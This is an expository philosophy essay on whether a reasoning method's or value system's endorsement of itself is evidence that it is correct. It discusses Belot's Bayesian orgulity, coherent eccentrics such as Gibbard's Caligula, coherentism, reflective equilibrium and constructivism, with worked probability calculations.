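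When incompatible methods each endorse themselves, their endorsements can still be evidence. Suppose someone thinks that method A is three times as likely to be correct as method B, that a correct method is certain to endorse itself, and that each wrong method independently has a 20% chance of doing so. If A is correct, the probability that both endorse themselves is 20%, and it is the same if B is correct. Learning that both do therefore leaves A three times as likely as B. But if some third method is correct, A and B are both wrong, and the probability that both endorse themselves is only 4%. Their endorsements therefore raise the odds of each against the third method by a factor of five.

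### Forecasters who each expect to do better

Suppose one person has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow and another has a credence of 0.9. Each can use their own credence to calculate the expected squared error of both:

| Credence used for the estimate | Expected error of 0.5 | Expected error of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Each expects the other to do worse by 0.16, the square of the gap between their credences. Each would prefer their own credences under any strictly proper scoring rule, and squared error also makes the two margins equal.

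Unlike the two estimates, the weather can show which credence is more accurate. If it rains, the credence of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 and the credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. If it stays dry, the errors are 0.81 and 0.25. Over many such days, the credence of 0.9 has the lower average error if it rains on more than 70% of them.

### Certainty of reaching the truth

A *Bayesian* starts with a prior and, as evidence arrives, rules out whatever the evidence excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities. It might seem that a Bayesian could at least admit that their prior may lead them astray. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that for some problems they can't. (Orgulity is an old word for pride.)

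Suppose someone sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic, meaning it repeats some block of digits forever. They succeed if their credence that it is periodic eventually stays at 0.5 or above when it is, and below 0.5 when it isn't. Whatever prior they start with, it assigns probability 1 to their success, yet they would fail on infinitely many strings.

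Two of Belot's examples show how this can happen. One person lists the periodic strings and gives the first a probability of 9/10, the second 9/100, and so on, so that the periodic strings get all the probability. Another treats every digit as the toss of a fair coin, which gives the periodic strings a total probability of zero. The first person stays certain that the string is periodic, and the second that it isn't. Both are certain that they will reach the truth, but exactly one of them does, whatever the string is.

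A more open-minded person, whose credence could still cross 0.5 in either direction whatever they had seen so far, has a different problem. Digits that look periodic could raise their credence above 0.5, then irregular digits could lower it below 0.5, and so on forever. Belot calls failure "typical" for such a person, in a sense that can be defined precisely with a game. Two players take turns adding as many digits as they like, the first trying to make the open-minded person succeed and the second trying to make them fail. The second player can always win by adding enough digits on each turn to push the credence above 0.5 and then back below it.

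Every method faces this difficulty, so Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for failing. He objects that they have to be certain they will succeed. A Bayesian will admit that tosses alone may never reveal whether a biased coin is a nickel or a dime. But Bayesians are as sure of success with the endless string as they are with estimating a coin's bias, where anyone who starts with a suitably broad prior really is almost guaranteed to succeed.

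A defender could question how much follows from calling the strings that defeat the open-minded person "typical". If that person's prior is an equal mixture of the two priors above, anyone who thinks the digits come from a fair coin will give those strings a total probability of zero. Belot acknowledges that a set can be large in one sense and small in another. He also considers forbidding open-minded priors, but a similar problem affects every Bayesian forecaster. If it snows exactly on the days when a forecaster gives snow a probability below 0.5, their forecasts will be badly calibrated forever, even though they were certain at the start that this wouldn't happen.

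Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Without that rule, a Bayesian can be less than certain of reaching the truth. Ruobin Gong and colleagues object that the supposedly modest credences offered in this debate are deceptive, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, argue that some of Belot's critics have attacked too strong a version of his argument and that there is a more compelling one.

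Bayesians who accept countable additivity, whether or not they are right to accept it, are all equally certain that they will succeed in Belot's problem. Their certainty is therefore no evidence that they will.

### Coherent eccentrics

Sets of values provide more extreme examples. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, his aims don't conflict, and he chooses effective means to them. If he judges sets of values by how much suffering they would produce, he will rate his own above those of a kind person. The kind person, who judges them by how much suffering they would prevent, will rate Caligula's lower.

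Sharon Street discussed several characters of this type in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday.

Whether a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays endorses his own values depends on what happens when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, begins with two readings of the example that Street distinguishes, then proposes a third. On one of Street's readings, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for Tuesday. His earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, because on Monday he has a reason to stop his Tuesday self from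 cancelling the operation. A test that required values to be stable over time would eliminate this version of him, but not someone who stayed indifferent to pain throughout Tuesday, or Caligula, who wants the same thing every day.

### Coherent stories about the world

*Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. The alternative-systems objection is that a person could invent many incompatible sets of beliefs that are all highly coherent. A detective novel, for example, may contain no contradictions and explain every event in it. If its contents fit together as well as a person's actual beliefs do, coherentism seems to imply that someone could be just as justified in believing the novel.

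People who held such incompatible sets of beliefs would also each rate their own set highest, because anyone who judges accuracy by what they already believe will find at least one falsehood in every set that conflicts with theirs. A believer in the novel could make their beliefs even more coherent by adding that its narrator is an excellent source of information.

Laurence BonJour tried to answer the objection in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He required that a person's system of beliefs treat a reasonable variety of their spontaneous beliefs as likely to be true. Spontaneous beliefs, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk, occur to a person without reasoning. Someone who believed the novel would keep acquiring beliefs that didn't fit it. They could adjust the story each time, but would probably find it hard to keep it coherent for long. BonJour argued that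 if a system stays coherent over many years of such input, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

This excludes most fiction, because its coherence wouldn't survive ordinary experience. It doesn't exclude stories designed to fit any experience, such as the hypothesis that a demon produces all our perceptions. BonJour argued that such hypotheses are less likely before any evidence comes in, but that judgement doesn't come from coherence. (He later abandoned coherentism.) His reply also implies that a system is supported mainly by having survived observations that could have counted against it, which is what Lipton required of a thermometer.

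Caligula can meet BonJour's requirement too. He can believe everything his senses tell him and be right about how much his victims suffer, because he disagrees with other people only about things that can't be observed.

### How much a pass is worth among many candidates

Suppose there are 100 candidate methods, exactly one of them is correct, and each is equally likely to be it. Let *c* be the chance that the correct method passes the test and *w* the chance that a wrong one does. Then

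probability that a candidate is correct, given that it passes = *c* ÷ (*c* + 99*w*)

Suppose exactly one of 100 equally likely candidate methods is correct, and the correct method is sure to endorse itself. If half the wrong methods also endorse themselves, 50.5 candidates do so on average, and only one of them is correct. Self-endorsement then raises a candidate's probability of being correct from 1% to about 2% (1 ÷ 50.5). If only 2% of the wrong methods endorse themselves, about three candidates do so on average, and self-endorsement raises the probability to about 34%.

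The results are lower if the correct method might fail:

| Chance that a wrong method passes | Correct method sure to pass | Correct method passes half the time | Correct method passes 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 33.6% | 20.2% | 4.8% |

If correct and wrong methods are equally likely to pass, a candidate that passes still has a 1% chance of being correct. If the correct method passes 10% of the time and wrong ones pass half the time, a pass is evidence against a candidate. For a proof system that claims to prove its own consistency, *c* is zero, so every row of the table would show 0%.

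How much a failure counts against a method also depends on how likely the correct method is to pass. If the correct method is certain to pass, a failure eliminates a candidate. If the correct method passes half the time and wrong methods pass 2% of the time, a failure only lowers a candidate's probability from 1% to about 0.5%. Pettigrew has become unsure, for some problems, whether the correct decision theory would endorse itself. Anyone who shares that doubt should be slower to reject a theory that doesn't endorse itself.

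The number of rivals affects the starting probability but not the likelihood ratio. If there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, a test that the correct method always passes and 2% of wrong ones pass still multiplies a candidate's odds by 50. But this raises its probability only from 0.1% to about 4.8%. A candidate with many possible rivals therefore needs strong evidence. Finding that many of those rivals pass is a separate point, because it shows that the test is easy.

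Candidate reasoning methods aren't equally plausible, and nobody knows how many there are. A critic can invent thousands of coherent, eccentric methods that endorse themselves, but if each deserves very little credence to begin with, together they may still matter less than one serious rival. The objection is strongest when the self-endorsing rivals were already plausible, as with two reasonable priors.

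### Narrowing the field first

A natural reply is to apply other requirements before testing for self-endorsement. Suppose a check against observation eliminates 90 of the 99 wrong candidates. Each of the remaining ten then has a 10% probability of being correct. If half of the wrong ones endorse themselves, passing the self-endorsement test raises a candidate's probability to about 18%. If 2% of them do, passing raises it to about 85%.

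This assumes that the methods that survive the check are no more likely to pass the test than those it eliminated. If all nine remaining wrong candidates pass, a candidate that passes still has a 10% chance of being correct. This happens with credences that obey the laws of probability, because they all endorse themselves under a strictly proper scoring rule.

Simplicity might be an independent requirement for values. If we should prefer simpler theories about the world, perhaps we should also avoid arbitrary distinctions in our ultimate goals. This would count against caring about every day except future Tuesdays, but not against Caligula's goal, since "cause as much suffering as possible" is as simple as "prevent as much suffering as possible".

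Another requirement is that a set of beliefs include an account of how its holder formed them, which gives the set more ways to fail. Imagine a moral theorist, Valerie, who thinks that there are objective moral truths, that past societies were mostly very wrong about them, and that societies don't tend to improve. She also accepts the morality of her own society. Unless she has evidence that her society is an exception, her view of history implies that its morality is probably very wrong too. Someone who had never thought about moral history could hold the same moral views without this conflict.

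Valerie's failure is informative because her beliefs about history could have been different, but she can remove the conflict by deciding that her society is the exception. The requirement is useful only if she needs historical evidence to decide this, because almost any morality will pass if she can do so just to restore coherence.

### Support from rivals

Another reply is to ask how a method's rivals rate it. Herodotus reports that after the battle of Salamis, the Greek commanders voted on which of them had fought best. Each put himself first, but most put Themistocles second. Because the voters had no stake in favouring Themistocles, their second-place votes are better evidence of who fought best than their first-place votes, which show only that commanders think well of themselves.

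The idea works less well for forecasters, because the winner depends on who takes part. Under squared error, a person's rating of another forecast depends only on how far it is from their own credence. With credences of 0.5 and 0.9, neither forecaster has more support than the other. If a third person with a credence of 0.8 joins them, 0.8 has the most support, and 0.9 has more than 0.5. If the third person's credence is 0.6 instead, 0.5 has more support than 0.9, even though nothing about the weather has changed. In general, the forecast closest to the group's average has the most support, so anyone could improve a forecast's ranking by adding people who agree with it.

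Rivals may also reject a method because they don't share its standards. A *fallibilist* holds that people can never be completely certain of anything. An opponent may accuse her of contradicting herself by believing this. But the opponent is assuming that people should believe only what they are certain of, which she denies.

In Belot's example, nearly all of an open-minded person's possible rivals would reject that person's prior on this sort of test. He shows that typical priors, in the same technical sense of "typical", give probability 1 to the failure of any particular open-minded prior. But the rivals are certain of their own success, just as the open-minded person is, so it isn't clear why their opinion should count for more.

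Support from a rival is most valuable when the rival's own standards could easily have led to a different answer. Pettigrew's calculations give expected utility theory some support of this kind, since risk-seeking users of Buchak's theory rated risk neutrality above their own attitude. But the risk-averse users in his table didn't, and most people who reject expected utility theory do so because they are risk-averse.

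### Agreement from different starting points

Convergence can be much better evidence. Suppose three people work separately on a question with ten possible answers. Each has a 40% chance of finding the correct one, and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. If all three give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is 96%, because three people rarely make the same mistake by chance. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 40%.

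Bayesian convergence theorems show that if two people agree about which possibilities have a probability above zero, each can be certain that their credences will converge as they see more of the same evidence. But the theorems don't apply to the two people who disagree completely about whether the string of digits is periodic, since each gives probability zero to everything the other considers possible. A person can't avoid the problem by starting with a prior that includes every possibility, because no prior does. Belot adds that philosophers have become more cautious about these theorems, which show that Bayesians expect to reach the truth but don't guarantee that they will.

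People can also converge because of a shared bias or a feature of the procedure. For example, after two red balls are drawn from an urn, Lewis's test would lead users of all Carnap's more cautious methods towards certainty that the whole urn was red, but their agreement wouldn't be a reason to believe it.

Agreement on an answer is good evidence for it if people would probably have disagreed had it been wrong. This is hard to establish for moral and philosophical questions, because people who agree have often read the same books.

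### Whether reflective equilibrium is enough

Philosophers often choose between systems by *reflective equilibrium*. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls proposed this method to address the worry that people's moral judgements reflect their personal history and other distortions. A person starts with considered judgements, leaving out those they made while upset or frightened or when they stood to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever they are less willing to keep, and they continue until the principles and judgements all fit together.

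Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still end up with an unreasonable view. They imagine a person whose considered judgements include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. The person is calm, has nothing to gain, and finds principles that fit these judgements. After making every adjustment the method requires, the person still accepts the claim, but believing it doesn't seem reasonable.

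A defender could require people to start only from judgements they are already justified in making. Kelly and McGrath think that this would exclude the killer's judgement, but that most of the interesting questions would then have to be settled before the method starts. We would need to know what makes some starting judgements justified, and we can't learn that from reflective equilibrium. The same problem arises for versions of the method that require some of a person's final commitments to be credible independently of how well they fit together.

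One reply to Kelly and McGrath is that the method's own rules limit where it can lead. Suppose a person accepts that people ought to use the method and that they should set aside judgements they make while frightened. That person then has a reason to reject moral principles that would keep everyone frightened, because nobody could then use the method. This seems to exclude a principle that would cause constant terror, but it probably doesn't exclude the original example, a requirement to kill occasionally, because that could leave most people calm enough to reflect.

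Recent critics of using reflective equilibrium to choose decision theories object that verdicts about cases can't support a theory directly. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger offers a tiny probability of an enormous benefit in return for a small payment. Most people feel sure they shouldn't pay, and they can make expected utility theory fit this verdict by putting an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. But a person's utilities are supposed to represent how much they value outcomes, so the critics think the person should first ask whether, for example, turning the universe into a utopia is less than a trillion times as good as saving one life. If they don't believe it is, their desire to avoid paying gives them no reason to adopt the limit.

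The critics accept that a verdict about a case can help people discover reasons they had overlooked, and that strong intuitions about cases could be evidence of reasons nobody has yet put into words. But to treat these intuitions as evidence, we would need grounds for thinking they are reliable, such as a record of similar intuitions that later turned out to be right, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

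This criticism weakens the support a decision theory gets from fitting a person's verdicts, since a person could adjust almost any theory to fit them. Incompatible systems remain a problem, though, because people also disagree about which reasons are compelling. Someone who finds it obvious that only an act's effects matter will choose causal decision theory, while someone who finds it obvious that logical connections between choices also matter may choose a different theory. Both can defend their choice without relying on a verdict about any case.

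### More than one correct system

The objection assumes that at most one of the conflicting systems is correct. *Permissivists* about rationality deny this for credences. They think the same evidence can make several credences rational, so two people with the same evidence might both be rational even if one has a credence of 0.5 in rain and the other 0.9. Each still has a reason to keep their own credence, because each expects the other's squared error to be 0.16 higher than their own.

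If permissivism is true, more of the candidates in the calculation are correct. Suppose 20 out of 100 are correct and sure to pass, and half the wrong ones also pass. A pass then raises a candidate's probability of being correct from 20% to about 33%. The likelihood ratio is still 2, so the final probability is higher only because the initial probability is higher. An extreme permissivist, who thinks that every coherent set of credences is rational, could say that any coherent set that endorses itself is correct, but they would already have known this from the set's coherence.

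Permissivism also changes only what counts as rational. If tomorrow is dry, a credence of 0.9 in rain will be less accurate than a credence of 0.5, even if both were rational. Learning that both are permissible doesn't help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Constructivism offers a more radical reply for values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes it as the view that there are truths about what people ought to do, but that these depend on what agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Street's version, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. People can still be wrong about their reasons. In Street's example, Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else, which gives her a reason to buy a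 calculator even though she sees none.

If Street is right, a person's values can't survive complete scrutiny by their own standards and still be mistaken. Surviving it would therefore be conclusive evidence that the values are correct, but only for the person who holds them. Caligula's values would be correct for Caligula and the kind person's for the kind person, so the two sets would no longer compete to be the single correct one.

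Street accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Many critics see this as a reason to reject her view. On that view, other people could still have good reasons to stop him, but they couldn't truthfully say that he had misjudged his own reasons. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard try to avoid this result by arguing that some moral judgements follow from every possible practical standpoint. If that were so, Caligula would be mistaken by his own standards and would fail the test. Street doubts that any substantial moral conclusion follows from every standpoint.

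The existence of coherent eccentrics doesn't itself support constructivism, because someone who believes in objective moral truths can say that Caligula is coherent but wrong. Someone unsure which view is right should also be unsure what Caligula's self-endorsement shows. It proves his values are correct for him if Street is right, but it shows little beyond his consistency if there are objective moral truths.
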